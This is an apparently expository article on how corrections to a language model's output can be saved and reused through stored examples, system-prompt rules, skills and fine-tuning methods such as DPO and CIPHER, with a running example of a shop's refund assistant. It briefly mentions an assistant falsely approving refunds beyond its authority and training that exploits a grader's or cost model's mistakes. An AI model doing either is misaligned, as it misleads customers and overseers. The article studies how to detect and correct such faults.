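# Correction interfaces for language models: from edited outputs to prompt fixes and weight updates

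## What a correction is and where it can be stored

A correction interface is the part of a software product that lets a person fix a mistake in a language model's output and saves the fix so the developer can use it to stop the mistake from recurring. A language model is a program that produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Chatbots, writing aids and customer support assistants use these models. Anyone can fix a single output by deleting a wrong sentence and typing a better one, but making the fix last is harder because a language model normally doesn't learn from the people who use it.

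### Why a correction normally disappears

A language model's output depends on its weights and on the text it receives. The weights are numbers inside the model, often billions of them, that are set during training. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) counts the weights as part of the model and the system prompt as an input. The system prompt is text that the developer places before every conversation to tell the model how to behave. It can be a core component of the product built around the model, but it contains no weights, and rewriting it does not change the model.

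*Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (2026) describes a language model as "trained once, frozen and deployed". The developer normally stops changing the weights after training. Every customer then uses the same ones, and no conversation changes them.

A correction often does work within a single conversation. Each time the customer sends a message, the product combines the system prompt, the conversation so far and the new message into an input and sends it to the model, which returns a reply. This exchange is called a model call. If the customer objects that a reply was wrong, the objection becomes part of the next call's input and will probably influence the next reply. Letta, a company that sells software for AI agents (programs in which a model carries out a task in many steps), points out that two copies of one model can behave like entirely different agents if their inputs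 differ. But when the next customer opens a chat, the product builds a new input from the same system prompt and a new message. This input doesn't include the objection and the weights haven't changed, so the model is as likely to make the mistake as it was before.

Some products get around this by saving notes as text outside the model at the end of a conversation and copying them into later inputs. Letta reported in 2026 that such memory has become a central feature of agent products, but that models do not reliably write notes useful for future tasks, and that a long-running agent's memory can deteriorate as a result.

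*Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* reports a more radical exception, in which a model with 27 billion weights diagnosed its own failures and edited the weights behind them, without any training. In one version of the procedure, the model first checked each edit on separate practice problems and could undo it. The researchers then tested the model on 490 other problems and found that its accuracy had improved significantly. Because the model found the faults itself, the experiment leaves open whether a shop employee's objection could enter the weights in the same way.

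### The refund example

Suppose an online shop uses a language model as its support assistant. A customer asks for a refund, and the assistant writes, "Your refund is approved." Only staff may approve refunds, and nobody has approved this one. An employee who reads the conversation changes the reply to "I have passed your request to our staff, who will reply within two working days."

The shop has 10,000 conversations a day, of which 300, or 3%, are about refunds. Each conversation takes five model calls, so refund conversations account for 1,500 of the 50,000 daily calls. A fix for refunds has to work in those 1,500 calls and should not affect the other 48,500.

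The employee's rewritten reply, kept together with the original, is an edit. If the shop also saves the model's input, then the input, the model's output and the edited output together make a corrected example. All three parts are needed, because the edited reply alone would show good service but not what the employee objected to, and without the input nobody could tell what situation the objection arose in.

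The scope of a correction is the set of situations in which it should change the model's behaviour. Even the full corrected example doesn't fully determine this scope. The employee removed a false approval, but she also added a handover to staff and a deadline of two working days. It is unclear whether the assistant should name that deadline every time, or whether the same restriction applies to exchanges or to a discount offered as compensation. If the shop draws the scope too narrowly, the assistant stops approving refunds but continues to approve exchanges. If it draws the scope too widely, a customer who only wants to know how long a refund takes has to wait two days for an answer the assistant could have given at once.

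### Where the shop can keep the correction

The simplest option is to store the corrected example and do nothing more. This has no effect on the next customer, but the shop can later train on the example, turn it into a test or show it to the model as a demonstration. For demonstrations, a product can keep many examples in a database and copy those that resemble the current case into the model's input. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* treats such a database like the system prompt, as part of the product but not part of the model.

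The shop can also write an instruction, a rule in words meant to prevent this kind of error, and add it to the system prompt. An example is "Never tell a customer that a refund is approved; pass the request to staff." The instruction takes effect at the next call and is then included in all 50,000 calls a day, although 97% of them have nothing to do with refunds.

A skill avoids some of that waste. It is a file of instructions with a short description, and the model opens the file only when the description fits the task. If the shop puts the refund rule in a skill described as "handling refund requests", the model can handle a conversation about a lost parcel without loading the rule. The new risk is that the model may not open the file when a customer does ask for a refund, in which case the rule has no effect. The decision to load a skill or an instruction for a given input is called the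 trigger, and the fix now works only when the trigger is correct.

Finally, the shop can change the weights by fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on a smaller set of data, here corrected examples or material made from them. The new behaviour then needs no text in the prompt. Fine-tuning can adjust all the weights, or it can leave the original ones fixed and train a small added set, called an adapter, which the developer can later remove.

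*Safe Error Correction for Language Models* (2026) describes an adapter, a module added to a base model. The base model's 4.65 billion text weights stay frozen, so removing the module restores the original model. Just before the base model picks a token, it represents the text so far as 1,536 numbers. The module compresses these to 128 numbers and uses them to adjust the score of each of the 262,144 tokens in the vocabulary. It has 34,013,185 weights, about 0.73% as many as the base model, and nearly all of them are used to compute the score adjustments from the 128 numbers. Its training data came from 83,400 pairs of a prompt and a correct answer.

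The choice between storing a correction in text and storing it in weights depends partly on speed. As of November 2025, Anthropic's developer guide said that fine-tuning takes hours or even days, while a changed prompt gives nearly instantaneous results. Its other reasons for preferring prompting were that people can read a prompt, that prompts usually still work after a change of model version while a fine-tuned model may need retraining, and that fine-tuning can make a model lose some of its general knowledge. The guide gave no measurements to support these reasons, so they are better read as a supplier's working experience than as findings. O'Reilly's *Prompt Engineering*, a chapter of a technical handbook, likewise advises getting the most out of prompts before turning to methods that need more resources.

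| Place | Speed | Reach | Readable by staff | Reversal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corrected example | Saved at once, without effect until something uses it | None by itself | Yes | Delete the record |
| System prompt | Next model call | Every conversation under that prompt | Yes | Delete the sentence |
| Skill | Next time the model opens the file | Conversations in which the trigger works | Yes | Delete or rewrite the file |
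| Weights | Hours or days of training | Every conversation with that model | No | Remove the adapter or return to a saved copy of the old weights |

Removing a correction from the weights is harder than it appears from the last row. A team that has trained fifty corrections into one adapter can quickly remove all fifty, but to remove only one, it would usually have to retrain on the other forty-nine. To remove one correction from a system prompt, the team only has to delete a line.

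Any fix can cause a regression, meaning behaviour that was right before the fix and is wrong after it. People cannot reliably foresee regressions by reading the new instruction or the training data, so the shop keeps regression tests and reruns them after every change. Each test is a stored input with a way to judge the output. The judge, or grader, may be a program, another model or a person. One test could contain the original refund request and fail any reply that claims an approval. Another could contain a question about how long a refund takes and fail any reply that sends the customer to staff. Both depend only on what the assistant writes, so the shop can use them unchanged whether the fix is in a prompt, a skill or the weights.

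### What the interface can offer the person

A correction depends first on what the employee can express. Clicking a thumbs-down takes a second and records that something in the reply was wrong. Highlighting "approved" shows the shop where the fault lies, though not what should replace it. A comment such as "only staff can approve refunds" gives the reason and may come closest to the rule the shop needs, but it is free text, so someone has to interpret it. Editing the reply produces a version that can go straight to the customer, but the shop then has to guess the reason from the difference between the two versions. An interface can combine these methods, and an edit with a one-line comment would tell the shop much more than either alone.

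Microsoft's *HAX Design Library* collects 18 guidelines for human-AI interaction, along with design patterns, which are reusable solutions to recurring design problems. Under *Guideline 9*, designers should make it easy to edit, refine or recover when the system is wrong. Its example is a navigation app that lets the driver change part of a recommended route to avoid roadworks.

Several patterns under this guideline correct only the output in front of the user. Microsoft's *Pattern 9B* recommends letting users edit every part of an output, either with the ordinary controls, as if they had written the text themselves, or with dedicated correction controls. Microsoft's *Pattern 9C* recommends that when a system changes the user's own input without being asked, it notify the user and offer a way to undo the change. Even if the shop's employee corrected every output with the ordinary controls,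 the assistant would keep approving refunds.

Microsoft's Pattern 9D, which is about teaching the system, keeps the editing but adds that the product must make clear to users that it will use their corrections as feedback for later learning. The employee may type the same sentence into the same box, but the edit is used differently afterwards, and she knows about that use.

Whether the employee knows how her edit will be used affects the quality of the data. Microsoft's *Pattern 15A* (2021) distinguishes explicit feedback, which a user gives on purpose to improve the system, from implicit feedback, which the system gathers from what users do anyway. If the employee believes she is only repairing one message, she may add an apology because this customer has waited three weeks. The apology is sensible in that reply but misleading as an example for 300 refund conversations a day. If she had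 known that the edit would serve as an example, she might have left the apology out or explained it in a comment.

She also needs to know how widely her change will apply. Microsoft's *Convey the consequences of user actions* asks that a product either update at once or tell users how their action will affect its future behaviour. Its example is a photo app that shows how tagging one person will affect other pictures. Microsoft's *Pattern 16A* puts the explanation before the action and asks designers to make the scope of the impact clear. In the shop, the employee is best placed to know the right scope, so a line under the edited reply could let her choose between this message only, all refund requests, and all requests that need staff approval.

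Microsoft lists two pitfalls of teaching by correction that are relevant to where the shop stores the fix. The first is delay, because if the correction waits for a training run, the employee may see the same mistake the next morning and conclude that correcting is pointless. The second is that repeated corrections can take the user more effort than the task itself. If the assistant made its mistake in all 300 refund conversations and each repair took a minute, the shop would pay for five hours of editing a day, and it would do better to let staff answer refund requests from the start.

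Ratings take less effort, but users with moderate views tend not to give any, according to Microsoft, which cites two studies of online reviews and trading feedback from 2006 and 2008. It is less certain whether the same holds for employees who correct a chatbot as part of their job. Microsoft wrote these patterns for AI products of every sort, and neither 9B nor 9D reports how much corrections improved a system. In 15A, Microsoft tells designers to work out with a machine learning expert what the model can learn from the feedback and how to use it in training.

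In that technical half, the shop first turns the edited refund reply into training data, then infers a rule from it and adds the rule to the system prompt. As rules accumulate, it moves this one into a skill that loads only for the conversations that need it, and tests the fix across many scenarios. It can then train the instruction into the weights by context distillation, which teaches a model to behave as if a text were in its prompt when it isn't, and check what else the training changed. Next, the shop has to combine corrections from many employees and customers, including those that contradict each other. Finally, it has to decide when to move a fix from the prompt into the weights at all, which depends partly on what suppliers still sell. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations* page, even active customers of its self-serve fine-tuning will be unable to start new training jobs from January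 6, 2027.

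## Turning an edited output into training data

The shop's corrected example has three parts: the model's input $x$, the false approval $y$, and the employee's rewritten reply $y'$. Before the shop can train on this triple, it has to decide what the edit should teach. Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues (2026) point out in *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* that an edit offers three training signals at once, which researchers usually study separately. The edited reply is a text to imitate. It is also one the employee preferred to the original, and the amount she changed is a penalty that indicates how far the original fell short.

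### Three ways to train on one edit

A language model assigns a probability to every possible reply. Write $\pi(y'\mid x)$ for the probability that the model $\pi$ produces $y'$ when its input is $x$. To imitate $n$ edited replies, the shop searches for the weights that maximise

$$L_{\text{imitate}}=\frac{\log\pi(y'_1\mid x_1)+\dots+\log\pi(y'_n\mid x_n)}{n}.$$

This is supervised fine-tuning. The probability of a reply is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so training on the refund edit makes "I" a more likely opening, "have" more likely after "I", and so on. The original reply, "Your refund is approved," doesn't appear in the formula, so it becomes less likely only because the probabilities of all replies have to add up to one.

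Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses both replies. It also needs a frozen copy of the model from before training, the reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. For any reply $z$ to the input $x$, let

$$r(z)=\log\frac{\pi(z\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(z\mid x)}.$$

This number is positive if training has made the reply more likely, negative if it has made it less likely, and 0 if nothing has changed. For a single edit, DPO maximises

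$$L_{\text{prefer}}=\log\sigma\bigl(\beta\,[r(y')-r(y)]\bigr).$$

With many edits, $L_{\text{prefer}}$ is the average of this expression over all of them. The function $\sigma(t)=1/(1+e^{-t})$ turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and the positive constant $\beta$ controls how strongly training keeps the model close to the reference. At the start, $r$ is 0 for both replies, so $\sigma$ is 0.5. If training doubles the probability of the handover reply and halves that of the false approval, then with $\beta=0.1$ the input to $\sigma$ becomes $0.1\times\log 4$, or about 0.14, and $\sigma$ rises to about 0.535.

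For the cost, Misra and colleagues use edit distance, the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one text into the other. If words and punctuation marks count as tokens, the original refund reply has 5 and the edited one has 17. Only the final full stop survives, so the edit takes 4 substitutions and 12 insertions, and the cost $c$ is 16. The shop then fits a cost model $f$, which predicts this number from the input and the original reply:

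$$\hat f=\arg\min_{f}\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\bigl(f(x_i,y_i)-c_i\bigr)^2.$$

In the reinforcement learning step that follows, the assistant writes new replies, the cost model scores them, and training makes replies with a low predicted cost more likely, with a penalty for moving away from the reference model. The employee's wording affects this step only through the number 16, so the assistant could learn that false approvals have a high predicted cost without seeing what she wrote in their place.

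### When each signal misleads

Suppose the employee is in a hurry and only inserts "not," so the reply reads "Your refund is not approved." The reply no longer gives a false approval, but the customer will read it as a refusal when nobody has decided yet. Training the assistant to imitate this reply would teach it to refuse refunds. DPO assumes only that the new reply is better than the old one.

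Misra and colleagues quantify the damage from partial repairs. Let $\gamma$ be the smallest probability, over all possible replies, that the editor replaces a reply with the ideal one. They measure the gap between two distributions of replies on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap), and prove that one round of editing shrinks the gap to the ideal replies to at most $1-\gamma$ times its original size. If the assistant starts at 0.8 and $\gamma$ is 0.25, the edited replies may still be 0.6 away. More edits of the same kind don't help, since a model that imitates them perfectly also ends up at 0.6. To lower the limit to 0.45, the shop would have to retrain, collect edits of the new model's replies and train again.

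Their guarantee for DPO doesn't contain $\gamma$. It requires that the log cover a wide enough variety of replies, and that the more strongly the ideal model favours one reply over another, the more likely the editor is to change the worse into the better than the reverse. The proof for supervised training uses the same assumption about the editor.

Imitation and DPO both take the edited reply as a whole, so a careless edit can teach the model a mistake. If the employee promises an answer within two working days but the shop's staff need five, both methods will teach the wrong deadline. *Actionable Feedback* (2026), a study of clinicians' edits to clinical documentation, warns against the assumption in earlier work that every such edit can serve as the correct answer.

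DPO can also make the preferred reply less likely, because its formula only measures how that reply's probability changes relative to the rejected one's. In the example above, the handover reply doubled in probability and the false approval halved. Suppose instead that the handover reply falls to half its old probability and the false approval to an eighth. The difference between the two logarithms is again $\log 4$, so DPO scores both outcomes equally, even though the second makes the assistant less likely to write what the employee wanted. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) describes the extreme case, in which the probabilities of both replies go towards zero. According to *DPO-Shift* (2025), as both replies become less likely, the model comes to favour replies that are neither the preferred nor the rejected one.

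*DPO-Shift* traces the problem to pairs of replies that resemble each other. This is worrying for corrections because many edits change only a word or two. However, *Unintentional Unalignment* (2024) found that edit distance, a count of the changes between two replies, did not generally predict the effect. A better predictor was a score based on how similarly the model represents the two replies internally. A simpler precaution for the shop is to compare the probability of the edited replies before and after training.

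The cost signal also fails because edit distance measures how much the employee changed, not how harmful the error was. Inserting "not" into the refund reply has a cost of 1, the same as fixing a spelling mistake. The full rewrite has a cost of 16. If the employee also opens with "I am sorry that you have waited three weeks.", the cost rises to 26, though the false approval is no worse than before. The cost model may also be badly wrong about replies unlike any in the log, and reinforcement learning will tend to find replies whose cost the model underestimates. Misra and colleagues propose a pessimistic version, which keeps every cost model that fits the log about equally well and uses the highest of their predictions. This is impractical to compute in general, so they analysed it mathematically but never trained a model on cost. Their experiments test only imitation, DPO and combinations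 of the two.

### Letting edits choose between trained models

The shop won't know in advance whether its employees will make thorough or partial repairs. It could train on both objectives together by maximising $L_{\text{prefer}}+\lambda\,L_{\text{imitate}}$, where $\lambda$ sets the weight of imitation. The imitation term falls whenever an edited reply loses probability, so it works against the weakness of DPO just described. But someone has to choose $\lambda$ before the assistant starts serving customers.

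Misra and colleagues therefore also train several models from the same log, one by imitation, one by DPO and one on the joint objective, and put all of them into service. A bandit algorithm, a procedure for choosing repeatedly among options of unknown quality, decides which model answers next. It tries each model once. From then on, in round $t$, it picks the model with the lowest value of

$$\frac{C(\pi)}{N(\pi)}-\alpha\sqrt{\frac{\log t}{N(\pi)}},$$

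where $C(\pi)$ is the total edit cost of that model's replies so far, $N(\pi)$ is the number of times it has answered, and $\alpha$ sets how much the algorithm explores. The first term is the average cost. The second is a discount for models with a short record.

Suppose two models have handled 70 conversations between them, with $\alpha=5$. Model A has answered 60 times at an average cost of 8, and model B 10 times at an average of 9. The discounts are about 1.3 and 3.3, which leaves A at 6.7 and B at 5.7, so B answers next even though its average is worse. If B's replies keep needing more edits, its discount shrinks and A takes over. Misra and colleagues acknowledge that if one model is better than the rest from the beginning, the shop would have done better to use that model alone than to explore.

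### Results with simulated editors

The researchers tested the methods on summarising articles and writing emails. The articles came from four domains, each with its own hidden list of preferences, such as a structured text with a professional greeting. The assistant, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion weights, never saw the list or the domain's name. A larger model, Qwen3-32B, played the user and edited each output to fit the list. A thorough editor applied every preference, while a partial editor applied only a random selection each time. The logs contained 20,000 edits for summaries and 10,000 for emails. They tested each method on 200 new tasks, always with the thorough editor, and repeated everything three times.

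The table gives the average edit distance per token of the assistant's output, so lower is better. Its columns show which editor produced the training data.

| Method | Summaries, thorough | Summaries, partial | Emails, thorough | Emails, partial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| Imitation | 0.54 | 0.93 | 0.42 | 0.45 |
| DPO | 1.08 | 0.83 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| Joint objective | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.49 |
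| Bandit over the three trained models | 0.28 | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.37 |

As the theory predicts, training by imitation on thorough edits nearly halved the editing that summaries needed, while training on partial edits barely helped. DPO did better than imitation on partial edits in both tasks, but on summaries with thorough edits it left the assistant worse than no training. DPO and the joint objective also produced models that repeated themselves until they reached the length limit, so the researchers cut off the repetition before scoring every method.

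The bandit was not the best method in any column, but it never fell more than 0.159 short of the best. The joint objective's largest shortfall was 0.161, and the difference between the two is much smaller than the variation between runs. When Llama 3.3 70B replaced the user in the test, the largest shortfalls were 0.086 for the bandit and 0.096 for the joint objective, again too close to separate. Both ways of combining the signals look safer than relying on one signal, but the experiment doesn't show which is better.

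One failed output is closer to the shop's problem. The assistant had learned from some articles that readers like question-and-answer summaries, and it used that format for an article whose hidden preferences were for foreshadowing and emojis. None of these losses includes the scope of an edit, so the model has to infer it from the inputs. An alternative is to infer a written preference from the edits, which makes the scope visible.

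Simulated users make such experiments easy to run and repeat, but they leave out much of what makes real edits difficult. A model that edits from a fixed list processes every output, without fatigue or changing preferences. Even the partial editor only makes fewer of the correct edits and is unlikely to introduce a wrong deadline. Swapping one simulated editor for another doesn't test any of these difficulties. *Actionable Feedback* likewise criticizes the earlier work from which Misra and colleagues took their setting for using fully simulated edits that were not informed by how real users edit. Misra and colleagues leave a study with people to future work.

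### Comments in place of edits

Sometimes it is easier for the employee to say what is wrong than to fix it. *Learning from Natural Language Feedback* (Chen, Scheurer et al., 2024) presents a method for this case called imitation learning from language feedback. A person comments on a faulty output, a second model rewrites the output to follow the comment, and the first model then trains on the rewritten version. In the shop, the second model would receive the comment "only staff can approve refunds" along with the false approval, and its reply would take the place of $y'$. After training, the assistant doesn't need the comment.

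They tested it on short Python exercises, counting a program as correct if it passed the exercise's tests. The starting model had 6.1 billion weights, which was small even then. They selected exercises on which it had failed in all 30 attempts and paid people to explain the fault in one failed program per exercise and repair it. They trained the rewriting model on the comments and repairs for 44 exercises. It then received comments on 128 other exercises and produced at least one correct program for 61% of them, which gave 78 programs to train on.

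After training on those 78 programs, the model solved 36% of new exercises on the first attempt, up from 26%. Training on the human repairs for the same exercises gave 33%, and training on the exercises' reference solutions gave 22%, which was worse than no training. Chen and colleagues suggest that the rewritten programs were more like the model's own output, so the weights had to change less. The result supports using comments where repairs are scarce. It doesn't establish that machine rewrites are better than human repairs, because the gap between 36% and 33% is small for a test of 100 exercises and the rewriting model had itself learned from human repairs.

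The content of the comments mattered. When the researchers gave an untrained rewriting model comments written for other programs, the share of exercises it could repair within ten attempts fell from 13.8% to 4.0%. When a language model of the time wrote both the comments and the repairs, the final score was at most 25%. Chen and colleagues expected that gap to narrow as models improved. They also found that the rewriting model succeeded less often when a comment addressed more faults, which is a reason for the shop to ask for one problem per comment.

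Summaries can't be checked by running tests, so in a second experiment a language model judged which of five rewrites best followed the comment. Human evaluators preferred the trained model's summaries to human-written ones in 31.3% of comparisons, against 28.9% for a model trained directly on human summaries. Combining comments with preferences worked best. When the researchers generated 64 summaries with the comment-trained model and had a second model, trained on human comparisons, pick one, the figure rose to 50.8%, level with the human writers. The summarization experiment used 5,000 training examples.

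### Stretching scarce expert comments

An expert in the shop's refund policy can comment on a few dozen replies a day, but reinforcement learning needs scores for many thousands. *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (Ye and Benton, 2026) uses the expert's comments to build a stand-in grader, which scores the rest. But training exploits the grader's mistakes. The expert's opinion of the outputs rises with the grader's scores for a while, then falls as the scores keep rising. The procedure stops training around that point, collects expert comments on the newest outputs, updates the grader and resumes training.

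They compared two ways of updating the grader: adding the comments to its prompt, either as full examples or condensed into a rubric, and fine-tuning its weights on them. One experiment trained Qwen3-8B to write short stories and the other trained Claude Haiku 4.5 to plan safety experiments, each with a grader built from the same model as the one being trained. They compared the results with the improvement from training on the expert's own scores throughout, which took on the order of 100,000 judgements.

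| Grader | Stories: share of the improvement | Stories: saving in expert judgements | Plans: share of the improvement | Plans: saving in expert judgements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original prompt, no update | 8% | – | 39% | – |
| Comments in the prompt | up to 35% | 50-fold | up to 35% | 30-fold |
| Comments in the weights | about 80% | up to 20-fold | 100% | 10-fold |
| Comments in the weights, more data | 100% | 3-fold | 100% | – |

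For the stronger model, then, adding comments to the grader's prompt gave no improvement over the original grading prompt. Ye and Benton also used the comments to try to improve the writing model's prompt, without changing any weights. This recovered 25% of the improvement for plans and none for stories.

The expert's written comments mattered more than the scores. A grader trained only on the scores broke down within 200 training steps after every update, while one trained only on the comments did as well as one trained on both. This is a reason to give the employee a text box as well as a star rating.

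Even with these savings, the lightest fine-tuning procedure began with 3,000 expert judgements and added 1,500 at each update. At five minutes each, the first batch would take one person 250 hours. The "expert" in both experiments was a language model, Claude Opus, and each method ran only once or twice. Ye and Benton concede that a model's judgements simplify a real expert's. An employee whose standards shift during the day might be harder for a grader to learn from.

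### How much real feedback tells a model

Editors and annotators in these studies were told to find faults, but ordinary users mostly complain in passing. Researchers disagree about whether such remarks are worth training on. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) calls them a noisy signal. It found that the requests behind positive feedback were slightly lower in quality and more toxic than randomly chosen ones. In one example, a user was pleased because the model had dropped its safety restrictions. Thanks from a customer whose refund the assistant wrongly approved would be similarly misleading.

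Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, argue that user feedback is useful and that the usual way of evaluating it hides this. They took strong answers to 500 difficult requests and had Gemini 3 Flash write four damaged versions of each, planting a different kind of error in each version, such as a reversed condition or a missing essential detail. Gemini 3 Flash and the much smaller Qwen3-8B then each tried to improve the 2,000 damaged answers, with or without simulated feedback that explained how to fix them. Gemini removed the planted error in 86.3% of cases without feedback and in 95.6% with it. Qwen's rate rose from 49% to 81% according to the paper's tables, and from 43% to 78% according to its text.

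Vaguer feedback helped less. On a subset of the answers, a remark that only named the problem raised Gemini's success rate by about 6 percentage points and Qwen's by about 17. Saying only that the answer was wrong raised Gemini's by about 3 points and Qwen's by about 10. A thumbs-down on the refund reply is equivalent to saying only that the answer was wrong. The employee's comment about staff approval falls somewhere between naming the problem and explaining the fix.

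With 1,000 remarks from real conversations, the share of user complaints resolved rose from 70% to 89% for Gemini and from 26% to 53% for Qwen. These figures are weaker evidence because the grader judged whether the new answer addressed the remark, and the model had seen the remark when writing only one of the two versions. Some of the gain may therefore come from following the remark rather than from giving a more correct answer. The grader also agreed poorly with a human annotator on this data (a Cohen's kappa of 0.24, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement), although it agreed well on the planted errors (0.81).

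The researchers then took the cases where only the version with feedback had solved the problem and asked a stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, which version was better. On the real conversations, it picked the right version in 34% of cases when Gemini 3 Flash had written the answers and in 54% when Qwen had. In the rest, it called a tie or preferred the answer that still contained the problem. It tended to favor improvements in style, and it failed most often on errors that a model couldn't find without help. If the shop uses a model to decide which employee edits are real improvements, the model may discard exactly those that contain information it lacks.

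*Edit Recommendation* (2026) offers similar evidence. It tested whether eight language models could predict the next change a user would ask for in logged conversations, and found that some requests are inherently hard to anticipate from the context. Such a request may contain a fact the model lacked, or it may be a whim. Don-Yehiya and colleagues had a model filter the real remarks for those that should apply to everyone who asks the same question, and only 47.9% passed. If someone asks for a pasta recipe and then says it should be vegan, the feedback is useful for that person but shouldn't apply to everyone who asks for a pasta recipe. Don-Yehiya and colleagues expect the benefit of the feedback to carry over to training, but they didn't train a model on it to test this.

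### What an unedited reply means

Most replies in the shop's log have no edit. Misra and colleagues record such a reply as an empty edit, with $y'=y$ and a cost of 0. This is reasonable for an email the user has read and sent, but not for a support conversation that no employee opened.

Suppose staff open 30 of the day's 300 refund conversations, find a false approval in 20 of them and correct each one. If the other 270 conversations are similar, 180 of them also contain a false approval. The log then holds 200 false approvals, of which 20 are corrected and 180 look like successes. Supervised training on the whole log would teach the model to imitate nine uncorrected false approvals for every corrected one. The cost model would learn an average cost of 1.6 for a false approval when the true figure is 16. DPO would learn nothing from the unedited replies, including those that staff had read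 and approved, because the two halves of its formula cancel when $y'=y$. The bandit could also favor a model whose replies nobody opens, because those replies are never edited.

*HelpSteer3* (2025), which trains one model to write feedback and another to edit based on it, treats an unchanged text as an unsatisfactory response to a request for changes. So the log has to record what the person was doing when she left the text unchanged.

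*Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (2026) studies a related signal, whether a user copies a reply. A satisfied user may copy nothing, so the absence of a copy doesn't imply rejection. The chance that an uncopied reply was good also varies, so a single correction factor for the whole log isn't enough. According to the paper, earlier methods had not solved the problem of learning under both conditions at once.

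More detailed records of behaviour can help. *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* (2026) trained a classifier to predict which response a user preferred. The classifier relied much more on the user's behaviour than on response length, which is often the most important feature in standard preference models. Few shops will want to track their employees' eyes, but they can learn a good deal from simpler records. The interface could store whether someone opened the conversation and offer a button that marks a reply as checked, so that only checked replies count as approvals. The shop could also have staff review 30 randomly chosen refund conversations each day. Reviewing only conversations in which a customer complained would miss most false approvals, because a customer who believes the refund is on its way has no reason to complain yet.

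## Inferring a rule from the edit and adding it to the system prompt

The shop can use an edit without training a model by working out which rule the employee had in mind and adding it to the system prompt as an instruction. Working out the rule is the hard part, because one edit is consistent with many rules.

### One edit, four possible rules

The employee replaced "Your refund is approved." with "I have passed your request to our staff, who will reply within two working days." She may have been following any of these rules:

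- A: Never approve refunds.
- B: Never announce staff decisions.
- C: Always give a time limit.
- D: Write longer replies.

The original reply breaks all four rules, and the edited reply satisfies them. More edits of the same kind don't help, since 300 false approvals corrected in the same words would fit every rule equally well. The shop needs replies that some of the rules would change and others would leave alone, such as the three below, all of which are true.

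| The assistant's reply | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Staff approved your refund yesterday." | keep | change | change | change |
| "Yes, we ship to Norway." | keep | keep | change | change |
| "Your parcel will arrive by Friday." | keep | keep | keep | change |

The shop may already have such replies in its log, but it can use only those the employee has read. Suppose the shop first gives each rule a probability of 25%, and assumes that she changes 80% of the replies that break her rule and 5% of the others for unrelated reasons. If she reads the reply about Norway and leaves it unchanged, the probabilities of A and B rise to 41% each, while those of C and D fall to 9% each. If she also leaves "Staff approved your refund yesterday" unchanged, the probability of A rises to 77%.

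A comment such as "Only staff can approve refunds" can be faster, because it makes C and D unlikely at once. But it doesn't settle whether the assistant may pass on an approval that staff have given, so A and B both remain possible.

Before it saves a rule, the interface could also show the employee the reply about Norway and ask whether she would change it. If she wouldn't, asking the same about the reply on yesterday's approval separates A from B. If she would, asking about the reply on the parcel separates C from D. Two questions are therefore enough to choose among four rules, and she only has to judge replies, which is already part of her job. This works only if the rule she wants is on the list. She may want the assistant to pass on refund requests and also say when staff will answer, which combines A with a narrower form of C.

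### How CIPHER infers a preference from edits

*Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits* (Gao, Taymanov and colleagues, 2024) introduces PRELUDE, a framework in which a language model infers the rule from a history of edits, without asking the user anything. In each round, the user supplies a context, such as a document to summarise. The assistant infers a preference from earlier edits, writes a reply that follows it, and receives the user's edited version. The aim is to minimise the total edit distance over all rounds without changing the model's weights.

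Their algorithm for this, CIPHER, keeps a list of past contexts, each with a preference written in words. A round has five steps:

1. CIPHER turns the new context into a list of numbers and finds the $k$ past contexts whose numbers are most similar.
2. If $k$ is more than one, the model condenses the preferences stored with those contexts into a single description.
3. The program puts this description into the prompt, and the model writes the reply.
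4. The user edits the reply, and CIPHER measures the edit distance.
5. If the distance is within a set tolerance, CIPHER stores the description it has just used with the new context. If the distance is larger, it asks the model which preference best explains the edit and stores the answer.

CIPHER tolerates small edits because a model shown an almost unchanged reply tends to infer that the user has no preference. This tolerance can also hide a serious correction. An employee who inserts "not" into "Your refund is approved" changes one token, so with a tolerance of five tokens, CIPHER would record the reply as fine.

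Gao and colleagues tested CIPHER on summaries and emails across 200 rounds, in the setting that Misra and colleagues later used for training. GPT-4 played both the assistant and the user, whose hidden preferences depended on the type of document. The table gives the total edit distance, averaged over three runs.

| Method | Summaries | Emails |
|---|---|---|
| No learning | 48,269 | 31,103 |
| One preference for all contexts, inferred from all past edits | 57,915 | 26,852 |
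| Five similar past edits shown as examples | 38,560 | 32,405 |
| CIPHER with five similar contexts | 32,974 | 10,058 |
| The true preference supplied | 6,573 | 1,851 |

CIPHER's total for emails fell further, to 8,391 (73% less than without learning), when it compared contexts in a different way. For summaries, the best reduction was just under a third.

The second row matters most for a system prompt, because an instruction there applies in every conversation. Using a single preference for all documents caused 20% more editing of summaries than using none. The inferred rule may have suited some documents, but it made the summaries of others worse. CIPHER avoids much of this by attaching each preference to the contexts where it arose.

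CIPHER still often inferred the wrong preference. For summaries, its description was closest to the true preference for that type of document in 48% of rounds, compared with 20% for guessing. For paper abstracts, the hidden list included a tweet-like style with emojis. CIPHER's description mentioned the emojis, but in rounds 20, 111 and 193 it also called for bullet points, which were not on the list. One likely reason is that a user who doesn't mind bullet points won't delete them, so no later edit corrects the mistake. Similarly, the shop could keep rule D for months if its employees don't bother to shorten long replies.

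As part of the study, three people edited summaries from CIPHER and from an assistant that knew the true preference. They left 60% of CIPHER's summaries unchanged and 76.7% of the other assistant's. The researchers had told them which preference to follow, so the test shows how good the summaries were, but not whether CIPHER could infer people's own preferences from their edits.

### Separating facts from guidelines

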